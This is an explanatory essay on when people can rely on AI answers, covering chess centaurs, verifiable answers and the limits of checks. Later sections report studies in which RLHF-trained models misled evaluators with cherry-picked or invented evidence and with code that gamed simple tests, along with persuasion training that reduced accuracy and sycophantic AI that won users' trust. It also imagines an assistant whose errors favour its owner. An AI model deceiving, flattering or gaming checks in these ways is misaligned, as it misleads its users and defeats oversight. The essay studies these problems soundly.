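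Edwards still thinks he contributed something. He told American Chess Magazine (2023) that people must not let their prejudices lead them to inferior openings, and that playing his favourite defence, the Kan Sicilian, now risks a loss. As White, he looks for positions with fixed pawns and room for slow manoeuvring, even if the engine rates them as level. So part of his skill is holding back his preferences, and part is choosing positions where there may still be an advantage to find. After an earlier final, Fischer argued in *A 30 month tournament* that the continuing success of certain players proves there is more to the game than copying engines. Their success suggests that they were doing something better than their rivals, but that could include buying faster computers.

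The draws could happen even if people were improving their engines' play. The Spectator Australia points out that better players make fewer mistakes and so draw more often, and that engines playing each other draw more often still. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a player who helped her engine would seldom win. Organizers would have to enter the same engine without her to measure her contribution.

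*Modeling the Centaur* simulated teams in which one program chose between the moves of two others: Leela, a very strong chess engine, and Maia, which imitates human players. In principle, a team could gain a lot by choosing well, but a chess expert could identify only a small part of the cases where one partner was better. A weaker partner can therefore have something to contribute even when people can't tell when to follow its advice.

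The history broadly fits Kong and colleagues' model, in which a person and an AI do better together than either does alone when the AI's accuracy is in a middle range, and the AI does best alone when its accuracy is higher. They suggest that developers could extend the middle range by training an AI to supply the evidence its user lacks, which could make the pair more accurate even if the AI alone became no more accurate.

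### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers larger than one that multiply to 8,051, but only seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 works. People can use a powerful AI for questions like this without depending on its reliability.

Mathematicians can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was found with the AI model Fable without knowing how often Fable is wrong. This famous conjecture in algebra concerned rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if a quantity calculated from such a rule, called the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another rule of the same kind reverses the first. In 2026, the counterexample showed that this is false for lists of three or more numbers.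 Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. To verify it, a mathematician can calculate the determinant and then show that two different inputs give the same output, so that nothing could reverse the rule.

A long proof is hard to check by hand, but an AI can write it in a formal language that a program such as Lean verifies line by line. The reader then relies on Lean instead of on the AI. She still has to read the theorem's statement to check that it is the one she wanted, because Lean would accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. That is usually far less work than reading the proof.

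With a perfect check, an AI's accuracy affects how many problems its user can solve, but not whether the answers she accepts are right. If an AI is right one time in ten and its attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will be right, and the check will pick it out. An imperfect check makes the AI's quality matter again. Suppose it passes every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. Then:

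- share of accepted answers that are right = *q* / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*))

If the check passes 1% of wrong answers, 92% of the answers it passes are right when the AI is right one time in ten, but only 50% when the AI is right one time in 100.

A check only helps if people make it, and Shaw and Nave's participants missed most of the errors that they could have caught in seconds. The proof checker Lean is more dependable than people partly because it checks every proof, including those that look fine.

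Many important questions have no quick check, such as whether a medicine will prevent a heart attack in ten years or whether a company should move into a new market. A doctor can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy, but that takes time and may carry risks. Microsoft's researchers could mark their system's diagnoses because they knew the expected diagnosis for each case. A typical physician found the answer in 36% of those cases, so could not have marked the system reliably without being given the answers. As AI systems overtake experts on such questions, fewer people will be able to tell which answers are wrong without waiting to see what happens.

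### When answers become more convincing but not more accurate

Training a model on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can reward answers that only look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about long texts or the programs it wrote. Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

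The model had learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran, although nobody had told it to deceive people. The time limit made its errors easier to miss, but people who use AI to save time are often in a hurry too.

People's accuracy when using an AI can fall even if the AI's own accuracy, as measured by a benchmark, stays the same. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. Its users accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they score 81%. After further training, the chatbot is still right 70% of the time, but users now accept 65% of its wrong answers, and their score falls to 73.5%.

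Developers can also train models to be persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. When these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate. Political questions, unlike puzzles, often have no correct answer, but the factual claims used to support a political opinion can still be false.

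Persuasiveness isn't always harmful. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a clearer style leads people to adopt more of its answers, both right and wrong, most of the extra answers they adopt will be right. The danger is greatest when training increases the persuasiveness of wrong answers more than that of right ones, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study.

Users may not object to answers that serve them badly, because they often like them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI. A flattering AI left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. OpenAI had this problem with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had given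 more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in trials with users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

An AI could also be highly accurate and still work against its users. Suppose a shopping assistant answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, but its ten errors all steer people toward products made by the company that owns it. If the errors were accidental, someone who had found it right hundreds of times would have good reason to follow it. But its record on questions where the company has nothing to gain is poor evidence of how accurate it will be when the company could profit from its answer.

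Counting errors would not reveal this, since ten errors in 1,000 is an excellent result. An auditor would have to check whom each error favours. If each was equally likely to favour the company or a rival, the chance of all ten favouring the company would be only about 0.1%.
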